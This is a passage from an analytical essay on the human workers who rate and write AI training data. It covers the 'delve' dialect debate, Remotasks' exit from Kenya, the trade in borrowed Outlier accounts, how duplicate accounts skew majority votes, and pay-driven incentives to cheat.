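In the online news Ugwuanyi studied, "delve into" was most frequent in several parts of Asia, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was at the top. Hern could still be right about business letters, since these were news articles. But the result raises the possibility that Indian workers are as plausible a source for the word as Nigerian ones, which would complicate his theory.

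In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) counted pairs of adjacent words and found that pairs containing "delve" were about four times as frequent in a Nigerian collection as in an American one. However, the Nigerian figure comes from five pairs in 400,000 words, and these may be only two or three uses of the word, since each use normally falls into two pairs.

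### Do raters prefer such words?

Juzek and Ward ran two experiments on this. In the first, 201 people in India chose between two versions of a scientific paper's abstract, both written by ChatGPT. One version contained at least three of the 21 overused words and the other contained none. The 607 usable ratings slightly favoured the version without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. When a form of "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, participants did significantly prefer the version without it. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated the word with chatbots. If so, the experiment can't show what raters preferred before that association formed. The researchers also had ChatGPT include the words whether or not they suited the abstract, which probably made those versions worse.

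Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to fix these problems. They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before and one from after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, continue nearly 10,000 abstracts. They listed the words that the later version used much more. "Nuanced", for instance, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million. They then had the later version write hundreds of abstracts for each of 50 papers, and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract had many of the listed words and the other had few.

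The researchers recruited 400 people to choose between the two versions. To resemble the people who do feedback work, 90% of the participants were from Africa and the rest were from Southeast Asia. The researchers discarded the data of 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

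The paper calls this preference highly significant, but its figures don't support that very well. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 and each pair of abstracts received about 135. A second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from a half. The published numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4% only about one and a half standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

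The experiment can't settle the argument about "delve", because the researchers had removed every abstract containing the word. They also didn't include a comparison group from Britain or the United States, and American raters might have shown the same slight preference or a stronger one.

If the preference is real, it may have little to do with dialect. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming an unfamiliar text may take impressive words as a sign of quality, or that younger people, who do much of this work, may like words that were already becoming more popular. *DialectLLM* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the dialect explanation. Native speakers of several varieties of English compared 100 pairs of replies per variety and said which better represented how a model should answer in their dialect. They often found strongly local features natural in a user's message but out of place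 in an assistant's answer. One Indian participant praised the preferred version for avoiding filler words and keeping its grammar clear. So Indian and Irish raters, as well as Nigerian and Kenyan ones, might well reward formal English.

### Does the preference survive training?

A taste shared by raters matters only if training carries it into the model. Researchers usually look for this by comparing a model before and after its assistant training. In their first study, Juzek and Ward measured how uncertain two versions of Llama 2 were about each next word in 10,000 human abstracts and in ChatGPT's rewritings of them. The base version was about equally uncertain with the human abstracts (1.62) and the rewritings (1.63). The chat version was clearly less uncertain with the rewritings (0.89) than with the human abstracts (1.05). This fits the idea that models acquire their characteristic style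 after the initial training on web text.

But assistants learn by imitating example answers as well as from ratings, and the comparison can't separate the two. In 2025 Juzek and Ward argued that ratings were the likelier cause, because nobody had linked the other differences between the versions to word overuse. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports a counterexample from successive versions of an open model, OLMo 3.1, each asked about 200 times to pick a word. The base version never chose "serendipity". After training on example answers, the model chose it 14% of the time, although the word appeared in only 395 of 2.15 million examples. Training on preferences between answers then cut that to 7%, and a final round of reinforcement learning cut it to 2%.

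This result covers only one word and one rather artificial question, but it means that a small number of examples can make a model overuse a word and that preference training can reduce the overuse. Hern could still be right, since his theory covers workers who write examples. But the result makes it risky to blame the raters for every word that a finished model overuses.

Newer methods are designed to isolate the effect of ratings. In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) compare human text with text from base and finished models in six families, and use the resulting score to ask whether preference training pushes models towards a "language of prestige". Such a score can help locate the stage at which a word becomes popular, but it can't identify the country of the people whose preferences the developer used.

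### A test using the closure of Remotasks in Nigeria

Chooi's study comes closest to testing the influence of a particular workforce. Scale AI shut off access to Remotasks in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If Nigerians helped to train Llama 2 but not Llama 3.1, Llama 2's writing should show more traces of their English.

Chooi had base and finished versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answer the same sets of questions. He counted the word pairs in their answers and measured how far each model's mix of pairs was from Nigerian and from American English, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The two base models were at roughly the same point between the two varieties. Assistant training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 a shorter distance away from it. The finished Llama 2 also tended to write "it is" where Llama 3.1 wrote "it's",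 which fits descriptions of Nigerian English as avoiding contractions.

This is the best evidence so far that a workforce can influence a model's style, but it has several gaps. Chooi's claim that Meta used Scale's Nigerian workers is an inference from Scale's wide use among AI companies and Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company. Meta may also have changed other parts of the training between the two models. And the Nigerian collection contained only written English, while some of the word pairs that indicated American English, such as "do you" and "and then", are typical of conversation. The apparent closeness to Nigerian English may therefore partly reflect closeness to formal writing.

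The results for "delve" don't support Hern's claim. The finished Llama 2 produced 7 word pairs containing it, or about 31 per million, and the finished Llama 3.1 produced 12, or about 49 per million. So Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian workers, used the word more. Chooi notes that Llama 2's use had grown more relative to its base version, but the base versions had produced only one and two such pairs. He concludes that the numbers are too small to settle the question.

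### Other possible causes

Chatbots seem to use "delve" more often than their training text does. ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 183 times per million words when writing abstracts, compared with about 3 in physics and computing preprints and less than 1 in Wikipedia and news. However, nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text the models were trained on. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which examines chatbots' frequent use of sentences of the form "not X but Y", points to the mass of advertising copy and motivational posts on the web as one cause. It treats human ratings as the more important cause, but acknowledges that this is inferred from studies of single words.

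Developers' instructions may also explain the way models write. Ugwuanyi notes that developers typically tell annotators to put correctness and consistency first, which favours standard English. A worker in Lagos who picks the stiffer of two answers may be following instructions from a developer in California.

The pattern also appears in other languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had a version of GPT-4.1 complete sentences from news stories and found that it overused verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages. Nigerian English can't be the direct source of the pattern in Polish or Turkish, though Juzek thinks preferences learned mostly in English may spread to words with similar meanings in other languages.

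Models' favourite words also change quickly. In Juzek and Ward's tests, "delves" fell from 183 uses per million in ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 in the later GPT-4o-mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. A change of workers could have caused these shifts, but so could a deliberate correction by OpenAI or raters who had grown tired of "delve".

### What a match would show

Suppose someone trained identical models on ratings from different countries, and the one with Kenyan raters produced text like Olang's school compositions. That would be good evidence that Kenyan English had influenced the model, but no evidence that the raters had been ghostwriters, because Kenyans who became nurses, teachers or accountants sat the same exam.

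A feature of AI models' writing would point to essay writers in particular only if it were more common in their work than in the work of other Kenyan graduates, and no published study has made that comparison. Essay writers may even be harder to recognise than their classmates, because their customers were mostly students in Britain and America who needed work that could pass as their own. The few people known to have both written essays for students and produced AI feedback data are better evidence of an overlap than any measure of word frequency.

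### Writers accused of using AI

Treating a style as proof of AI use can harm people who write that way themselves. Olang explains that detection software often measures how predictable the words are and how much sentence length varies. Kenyan pupils learned to write smooth, balanced and rather predictable prose, so the software can easily mistake an honest writer for a machine. Earlier research cited by both Juzek and Chooi found that detectors are biased against non-native writers of English. Juzek also warns against using lists of overused words to judge who wrote a text. Chooi suspects that the bias would be worse for people from countries that supply feedback workers, if models do pick up the workers' style, but he hasn't tested this.

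Two publishing disputes show how much can depend on such a judgement. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes the argument over whether Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian, wrote the story that won the Caribbean regional award in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers. Now human writers are on trial* reports on Falade, an author whose manuscript had reportedly attracted an offer of more than $2 million at auction. His agents withdrew it, saying they could no longer authenticate how it had developed. Falade denies using AI to write the book and says that racial bias shaped the response.

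## Who is behind the account?

A data vendor usually has a name, an address and an identity document for each account. These records should be a better guide to its workforce than a chatbot's prose style, but they identify whoever opened the account, and somebody else may be doing the work. In Facebook and WhatsApp groups, people openly buy and sell accounts on AI feedback platforms, and Kenyans appear there as sellers and as workers for hire. One likely reason is that many Kenyans learned this kind of work on a platform that then shut them out.

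### How Remotasks left Kenya

Until March 2024, Kenyans could work on Remotasks under their own names. *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) lists copywriting, AI model training and media labelling among the tasks. So some of these workers had probably written or judged text for a chatbot.

Okinyi (2024), who had worked for Remotasks in Nairobi, recorded the testimonies of other former workers in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*. By Okinyi's account, the trouble began in December 2023. AirTM, the service that passed on their pay, emailed them that it was investigating their Remotasks earnings, and they found they could not withdraw the money. AirTM later emailed them that it was freezing their accounts because of claims that they had obtained the money improperly. The money went back to Remotasks, which permanently closed the workers' accounts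 on 9 March 2024. One of them, Chris, could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend. The Standard's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* quotes another user who lost a balance of $45.

Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, denies owing anything. Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that the company said it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid for every completed task. It told CBS News, more narrowly, that it had paid for work done "in line with our community guidelines". That statement doesn't contradict the workers' complaint. Ephantus Kanyugi of the Data Labelers Association told CBS that the platform would close an account the day before payday and cite a violation. Individual breaches also can't fully explain why Remotasks locked out every worker in Kenya. Gold, a technology journalist summarising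 a report by Rest of World, wrote that workers in Nigeria and Pakistan lost access in the same month.

Scale was also trying to keep Kenyans off at least one valuable project around this time. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes documents that Inc. magazine obtained about Scale's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Under the memos and guidelines, staff were to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, to stop "spammers" from submitting worthless work. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees that clients asked for. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it removed spam before anything reached customers.

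If the manager is right, Scale was using nationality as a crude substitute for checking individuals. Such a rule excludes every honest Kenyan, but a dishonest one can return with an account from another country. Exclusion by country didn't end with Remotasks. Okeke (2026) reports in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that skilled Nigerians still can't get onto the most valuable platforms.

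### What a Western account is worth

A platform that accepts workers from poorer countries may still pay them less for the same task. In one job advert, Scale AI offered writers up to $17 an hour, but said that "hourly rates vary by country" and that the preferred location was the United States. It suggested some experience of professional writing or a humanities degree, but required neither. Many Kenyan essay writers could have done the job, but Scale AI would not have paid them the American rate.

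A worker in Kenya who used an American's account and received 40% of a $17 hourly rate would earn $6.80 an hour, more than twice the $1 to $3 that the Kenyan taskers Dzieza interviewed were making in early 2023. The American would keep the other $10.20 without doing any of the tasks. Expert work pays more. Rojas found Outlier offering specialists $30 to $50 an hour, which would give the worker $12 to $20 at the same 40% share.

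But advertised rates overstate what people earn. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. Several said they got no pay for training and meetings. A language specialist in Portugal put the real rate at about $4 an hour, and a worker in the United States put it at less than $5. Forty per cent of $4 is $1.60, no better than the Kenyan rates of 2023. A borrowed account is therefore worth having mainly when it comes with well-paid projects and a steady supply of tasks.

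### An investigation with two invented identities

The same reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, investigated the trade in accounts for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. They explain that vendors recruit so many people that they automate the sign-up. Once an applicant has entered personal details, supplied identity and tax documents and set up a way to be paid, the account is "ready to task". The reporters posed as two people to find out who was trading in such accounts.

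The first, "Bartolome", had a Spanish phone number. He joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members called "Remotask Accounts", which had no apparent official link to the company. "Felix", a man with a Kenyan number, contacted him and asked to open an Outlier account with his details. Felix planned to use the account himself or possibly sell it, and said he got ten such accounts ready for work each day. The reporters went along with the plan until Outlier asked for a photo of Bartolome's ID. They then broke off contact, so they didn't find out whether the account would have passed the check.

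Bartolome also tried to buy an account. "Rehan", another man with a Kenyan number, said he had one that paid $35 an hour and asked $70 for it. After Bartolome paid, Rehan asked for $30 more, then another $50. Bartolome paid the $30 but refused the $50, and never received the account. A different member of the group invited him to join a credit card fraud.

The reporters also posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who advertised in a Facebook group for someone to do Outlier tasks on his account for 40% of the earnings. An Indian man tried to sell him access to an Indian account for $25 instead. Tudor spoke to six other people, all from Kenya. Victor said he already worked on a Canadian account, whose owner gave him 50%. Jonathan, a maths specialist from Nairobi, sent images of an Italian account he had used until its project disappeared. Mugo offered a team of taskers but had no accounts for them, because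 Outlier had blocked 40 for reasons he couldn't work out. The taskers all said they could get past the platform's location checks.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the tasks. Outlier didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check before starting, that it looks for signs of fraud in how people behave on the platform, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. Mugo's complaint suggests these measures work at least some of the time, and an American student who worked for Outlier in Germany had noticed many more bans. If the images from Victor and Jonathan were genuine, though, Outlier had missed both of them for a while.

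The investigation is good evidence that the market exists, but not of its size. The reporters describe about ten contacts, all from groups where people trade accounts. Most of their claims are unverified, and they had reason to exaggerate because they were selling something or asking for work. Rehan may never have had an account to sell. Mugo claimed to coordinate projects for Remotasks, which is unlikely because the company had left the country. The contacts' nationalities are also uncertain, because false locations are sold in this market and a Kenyan phone number is weak evidence of where someone is.

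Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider reported the problem. Internal documents also showed that Scale had been fighting duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years. But some of the accounts for sale were fake, and a group may have many members who never buy anything, so the number of groups is a poor measure of how many people do feedback work under someone else's name.

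### The same arrangement in the essay trade

Kenyan essay writers were renting and subletting accounts years before Outlier existed. In Walker's survey, 33% of writers had no account of their own, 35% had one and 30% had two to five. Some mills accepted only applicants who appeared to be in a Western country, so some writers paid a contact there, usually a friend of a friend, to open an account in the contact's name. Felix wanted much the same favour from Bartolome.

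Orders could also end up in other countries without the mill or the student knowing. Brian, one of Walker's interviewees, passed some of his to people in China, Uganda, Portugal and elsewhere. Walker found that account holders typically paid hired writers either 10 to 25% of the client's price or a flat rate of about 200 shillings an assignment, whereas Tudor offered 40% and Victor said he was getting 50%.

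In both trades, the person who passes the checks may not do the work. An essay mill's account holder usually read the work before sending it on, partly because the mill could ban an account for poor writing or plagiarism. But the Western account owners whom AlgorithmWatch describes get paid for doing nothing, so they may never see the feedback submitted in their name. Subletting might therefore harm quality more in feedback work than it did in essay writing, although a team leader like Mugo may check what his taskers produce.

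This similarity is not evidence that essay writers brought the practice with them. AlgorithmWatch doesn't report whether any of its contacts had written essays, and account trading is also common in jobs that involve no writing. Fortune (2025) covered a watchdog group's finding that Facebook hosted a thriving black market in driver accounts for Uber and DoorDash. An expert told AlgorithmWatch that people in South America sometimes sell a valuable account to pay off debts. This trade seems to arise wherever platforms pay by the task and have little contact with their workers.

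Some account sharing has little to do with fraud. Members of a family may take turns completing tasks on one account. A specialist in gig work told AlgorithmWatch that undocumented migrants borrow delivery accounts from friends, sometimes without paying, because they have no other way to work. A family that shares an account may not mean to mislead anyone, but the developer still receives several people's judgements labelled as one person's. If the platform measures how consistent each rater is, the family may look like a single careless worker.

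### False countries and false expertise

Whether a false record spoils the data depends on the task. If Jonathan solves a maths problem correctly, it doesn't matter that the account is Italian. But if the developer wants to know which of two replies sounds more natural to an Italian, the false record matters a good deal, because the developer is getting a Kenyan's guess.

Expertise is harder to judge. Victor offered maths, chemistry, biology "and more", on an account from any country. He may be as capable as he claims, but if the degree on file belongs to the Canadian owner, the developer can't tell what its rater has studied. It may give his answers extra weight as an expert's, or pay more for them, because of someone else's degree.

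Accounts registered under false countries also complicate research on where a model's style comes from. Chooi's comparison of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 relied on Scale having shut Nigerians out between the two releases. If some Nigerians kept working through accounts registered in other countries, the two workforces differed less than they appear to in the records, and any effect of the exclusion would be harder to see.

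### Five votes from two people

Developers sometimes ask several people to judge the same pair of answers, so that one person's mistake doesn't decide the result. This works only if the votes come from different people. If five people each choose the better answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time.

Now suppose one person controls three of the five accounts, a second person controls the other two, and each votes the same way from all their accounts. The five votes reflect at most two people's judgement, and under majority rule the person with three accounts always decides the result. Although the developer has paid for five opinions, the result is right only 70% of the time, as often as that one person is.

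The duplicated votes also look more reliable than real ones. Five independent raters would all agree about 17% of the time, while the two people with five accounts would produce a unanimous verdict 58% of the time. A developer who kept only unanimous verdicts would be wrong on about one in six of them with the duplicated votes, compared with one in seventy with independent raters.

This can happen only when two or more of one person's accounts receive the same item. Suppose one person controls 40 accounts, the number Mugo said his team had lost, and a platform picks five accounts at random for each item. In a project with 800 accounts, two or more of the five would belong to that person on about 2% of items. In a project with 100 accounts, that would be true of about two-thirds of items. The risk is therefore greatest in small projects, such as those for a less common language or a narrow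 specialism. No published study has measured how often this happens.

Even when each item gets only one rating, with no vote to distort, a person with several accounts can supply more of the data than the developer intended. The reward model will then reflect that person's preferences more.

Honest raters can suffer too. If a platform scores workers by how often they agree with the majority, and one person controls three of the accounts rating the same items, an honest rater who disagrees with that person will lose marks even for a correct rating.

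### Why workers keep spare accounts

*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some labellers keep several accounts in case a platform suspends one for breaking its rules. A person who can switch to another account has less to lose from careless work on the first. In the essay trade, an account with years of good reviews could cost thousands of dollars, so its owner had a strong reason to protect it. Feedback accounts seem cheaper and easier to replace, judging by Rehan's asking price of $70. But Victor told Tudor that people got suspended for poor work, so Victor at least had a reason to be careful.

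Workers who follow the rules can lose accounts too. A man in India told AlgorithmWatch that he had spent about three days comparing pairs of chatbot answers for Outlier and had earned some $20 to $30. Outlier then suspended his account without paying him, telling him by email that he had breached its policy. He got no proper response when he asked about it. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible spreadsheets in which Scale marked some contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned". A spare account protects someone who depends on the income from a mistaken ban, but it can still lead a developer to count one person as two.

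## Does the risk come from the workers' past or from how the work is paid?

One explanation of careless or dishonest feedback is that the way platforms pay for the work tempts almost anyone who does it. A worker with a spare account also has little to fear if a platform closes the first one. Another explanation is that some workers bring bad habits from earlier jobs, and that people who once wrote essays for students are especially likely to. A vendor that accepts the first explanation has reason to change its pay and deadlines, while one that accepts the second would try to keep former essay writers out.

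The evidence favours the first explanation, although no known study has tested the two against each other on real feedback workers.

### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a platform offers $3 for a written answer. Writing it honestly takes 20 minutes, while getting it from a chatbot and tidying it up takes 4. The worker's time is worth $9 an hour, because they can fill any spare minutes with more tasks. If the platform catches someone using a chatbot, it withholds the $3 and closes the account, but it catches only 2% of such answers. (All these figures are illustrative.)

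The shortcut saves the worker 16 minutes, worth $2.40, but carries a 2% chance of losing the $3 fee and everything they would have earned from the account later. If they expected to earn another $50, the average loss is 2% of $53, or $1.06, which is less than the time saved is worth. If they expected another $500, the average loss is $10.06, which is more. The worker breaks even at $117 in expected later earnings.

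In general, the shortcut pays when

v(t_h − t_s) > q(w + L)

where

- v is the value of an hour of the worker's time
- t_h and t_s are the hours needed for the honest job and the shortcut
- q is the chance of getting caught
- w is the fee for the task
- L is the future earnings the worker would lose.

A worker who takes the shortcut on every task will be caught, on average, once in 50 tasks. Over those 50 tasks, they save $120 worth of time and lose one $3 fee, so they come out ahead unless the account was worth more than the remaining $117.

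The hours of expected work needed to add up to $117 depend on what else the worker could earn. Someone with no other prospects would lose $117 by losing 13 hours of future work at $9 an hour. Someone who could earn $6 an hour elsewhere would lose only $3 an hour, so the same loss would take 39 hours. Someone who could start an equally good job the next day would never lose that much.

The break-even point would be 13 hours' work at any rate of pay, as long as the fee and the value of the worker's time rise and fall together. A specialist on $100 an hour saves $26.67 with the same shortcut and breaks even at $1,300, which is also 13 hours' work. So low pay doesn't by itself make cheating worthwhile. It matters more whether the job pays better than the alternatives and whether the worker expects it to last. This may help explain why vendors have also dismissed well-paid Western experts for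 using AI.

Account sales and platforms' mistaken bans both weaken the incentive to be honest. Rehan, the seller who took money from AlgorithmWatch's reporters, first asked $70 for an Outlier account. If a banned worker could really get a working account for that price, a ban would never cost them much more than $70, and the shortcut in the example would always be worth taking. If mistaken bans take honest workers' accounts on 1% of tasks, and cheats lose theirs on 2%, honesty lowers the risk by only one percentage point, and the break-even point rises to $237.

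An essay writer with a good account had much more to lose. Kennedy, the former teacher whom the BBC interviewed, had paid as much as $4,550 for one. A 2% chance of losing that is an expected loss of about $91, far more than 16 minutes of work in this trade pays. The same person might therefore take great care over a student's essay and very little over a rating task. Writers hired to work on someone else's account had less to lose.

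The formula leaves out conscience. Many people won't cheat even when they are sure to get away with it. To account for this, we can add a term m to the right-hand side, the amount of money a person would give up to avoid cheating. Someone who would give up $2.40 rather than pass off a chatbot's answer as their own will do the task honestly even if nobody ever checks. If years of writing other people's essays make a person less honest, the effect would be to lower m.

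But a worker's past could matter even if their conscience is the same as everyone else's. A person who has spent a year humanizing AI text for students may be better at avoiding detection. If that cuts the chance of getting caught from 2% to 1%, the break-even point again rises from $117 to $237.

### Time limits

The best account of time pressure on chatbot raters is a Guardian article by Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's AI products. Casilli (2025) reprints the article in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Most of the raters were in the United States, where pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for the more specialised "super raters".

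Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Another rater started with 30 minutes per task, but after about six months she had 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes longer, and she came to doubt the quality of her work. Reading two such responses at an ordinary speed would take about four minutes, so if a task involved comparing two, the shorter limit would have cut the time left for checking facts from 26 minutes to 11.

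Rebecca Jackson-Artis, an experienced writer, joined in autumn 2024 with less than a week's training. Her managers first told her to put quality before quantity, then began asking why she had spent an hour on one task. Two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". One of her tasks was to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she had no expertise in.

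GlobalLogic pays by the hour, so Jackson-Artis couldn't earn more by rushing. But managers could see at once how long she took, while a mistake about chemotherapy might never be noticed. If a company is more likely to dismiss a slow, careful rater than a quick, careless one, even an honest rater who badly needs the job has a reason to be careless, and the ratings can get worse.

Google told The Guardian that the ratings are one of many aggregated measurements of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact" its models. That may limit the damage, but it doesn't address the complaint that raters lacked time to do the job well. The complaint isn't new. Documents from 2023, obtained by Bloomberg and quoted in OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*, show that raters of Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had as little as three minutes to check some answers.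 Their pay was as low as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Outlier enforces its time limits more harshly. Workers told AlgorithmWatch that their pay rate drops after the allotted time, and that on some projects they get nothing if they haven't finished when the extra time runs out. A teacher in the United States with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one but couldn't find the other before time ran out, and faced getting no pay for the task.

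Suppose a rule like this stops payment after 19 minutes, and the worker in the earlier example needs the full 20. Using the chatbot now saves $2.40 worth of time and also secures the $3 fee, which the honest worker loses, so the break-even point rises from $117 to $267. One language specialist told AlgorithmWatch that most of Outlier's one-hour tasks were too hard to finish in an hour, so running out of time is probably common on at least some projects.

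### Unpaid hours and uncertain work

John, a British student about to start a PhD in literature, worked for Outlier at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which brought his pay down to roughly $11.25 an hour. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. "I'm still on their system but honestly can't be arsed with it," he told AlgorithmWatch. Someone who gets so little work through an account has little reason to protect it.

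Other workers have fared no better. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platforms. About a third of that time, 7.8 hours, was unpaid. In Portugal, an Outlier worker described colleagues who stayed up all night to grab tasks as they appeared. The worker sometimes got an email at one in the morning about new tasks, which were gone by breakfast.

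Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* has the largest set of figures on the American workforce, based on a survey of 160 data workers and 15 longer interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for a 29-hour week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% got paid for that time. Someone who works the median week and waits another eight hours without pay earns about $11.75 an hour overall.

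In the same survey, many respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the work accurately. Of all respondents, 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A trade union and a campaign group carried out the survey, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages may overstate how common these problems are, but the results match what GlobalLogic's raters described.

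Over a third of respondents (36%) also believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. A person who thinks the job will disappear expects less future income from it, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

In Kenya, conditions are often worse, though most of the evidence concerns data labelling and content moderation. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* summarises a Rest of World investigation into companies that recruit through WhatsApp and offer no contract. Workers, many of them students, label videos for up to 12 hours a day and can earn as little as 700 shillings (about $5.42), or 45 cents an hour. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025) describes one of these workers, Ken, watching clips of waves and yoga poses over and over at three in the morning to decide whether they are in slow motion.

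At 45 cents an hour, the break-even point of 13 hours' earnings is a little under $6, so a worker like Ken would need to expect only slightly more than one further day's work for honesty to pay. Someone with no contract may not be able to count on that. But youth unemployment in Kenya is very high, and a person with no other income may be desperate to keep even a bad job. We can't tell from the formula which matters more to any given worker.

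AlgorithmWatch surveyed Kenyan AI workers in 2026 through encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups. Its article quotes individual answers but gives no sample size or percentages, and most of the people in it moderated content. Vivian said her employer's system measured tasks per hour more and more aggressively, and that a small drop in speed or a disagreement with the automated quality check could affect her bonus and her shifts. Lawrence had to work faster and reach a higher accuracy score at the same time. Both have spent time "on the bench", suspended without pay but still on call, and Vivian's employer never called her back. Andrew, who has worked in the industry for years, said he can be fired at any time of the day.

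Unlike John, these workers have a lot to lose. Someone whose rent depends on a weekly score will try hard to keep it up, but that leads to good work only if the score measures good work. Aman, a moderator from Tigray in Ethiopia, had to make instant decisions about ambiguous posts from the war there, and disagreements counted against him. Someone in his position may learn to guess which decision will score well.

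Better pay doesn't necessarily bring security. Mercor and its competitors recruit lawyers, doctors and bankers, sometimes for hundreds of dollars an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). But when Dzieza returned to the subject for The Verge and New York Magazine in 2026, he found professionals waiting anxiously for work to appear. An extract in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) describes their relief at an announcement of new tasks at seven in the evening. One asked how long the tasks would last and another asked "whether I can sleep or not", but they got no answer and swapped tips on staying awake.

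### Does dishonesty carry over from one job to another?

Nobody has followed essay writers into feedback work and measured how honest they were. The nearest research, on other occupations, has examined whether a workplace encourages people to be dishonest while they work there, and whether dishonest people seek out jobs where they can profit from cheating.

Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal ran the best-known experiment on workplaces, reported in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked half of them about their jobs and the other half about their leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online. Participants knew before each toss whether heads or tails would win them $20, so a liar could make up to $200 (Chicago Booth Review, *How banking industry breeds dishonesty*,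 2015).

Bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected by chance. Those who had just been thinking about work reported 58.2%, so they must have reported about one in six losing tosses as wins. This group had clearly cheated, though no individual could be identified as a liar.

If that result is right, it is fairly good news for former essay writers. The bankers were about as honest as anyone else until they were reminded of the bank, and Maréchal told Inverse that bankers "are not particularly dishonest". Similarly, someone who leaves the essay trade might leave most of its bad habits behind. This would be less likely for someone who does feedback work with old colleagues, in the same WhatsApp groups and on a borrowed account, because the new job would keep reminding them of the old one.

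However, Vranka and Houdek (2015), in *Many faces of bankers' identity*, accept the numbers but question the explanation. Questions about work might have made the bankers think about money, or feel that they deserved more of it. The bankers may have been acting out the public's low opinion of them, whatever their colleagues thought about cheating. Thinking about leisure might also have made the comparison group unusually honest. When the original researchers asked a separate group of bankers to guess what percentage of wins the leisure group had reported, those bankers guessed 57.1%, well above the real figure.

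Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, 2019). They saw some dishonesty, but asking people about their work made no significant difference. Cohn and his colleagues replied that the new study had tested a different kind of bank. The original bank did trading and investment banking and had been in several high-profile legal disputes, while the new participants worked in commercial banking (Ritter, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, 2019). Rahwan and her colleagues had approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*), and a bank with something to hide would probably have refused.

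The replication makes it unwise to generalise from the bank that Cohn and his colleagues studied to other workplaces, though it doesn't prove they were wrong about that bank. Generalising from bankers to Kenyan students writing essays at home would be even less wise. If Vranka and Houdek are right about reputation, treating former essay writers as likely cheats might also make some of them cheat.

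Research on who chooses which job gives more reason to worry about people's pasts. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the numbers, and paid them more for higher ones. About 34% reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1% of the time. The students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job, which in India can offer opportunities for corruption.

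The researchers also gave the task to 165 government nurses from an earlier study by Hanna and a colleague, which had recorded absences through random checks over two years. Nurses who reported above-average dice totals, a sign of lying, were 7.1% more likely to have been fraudulently absent. *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* reports a similar link between cheating in laboratory tasks and fare dodging among public transport passengers.

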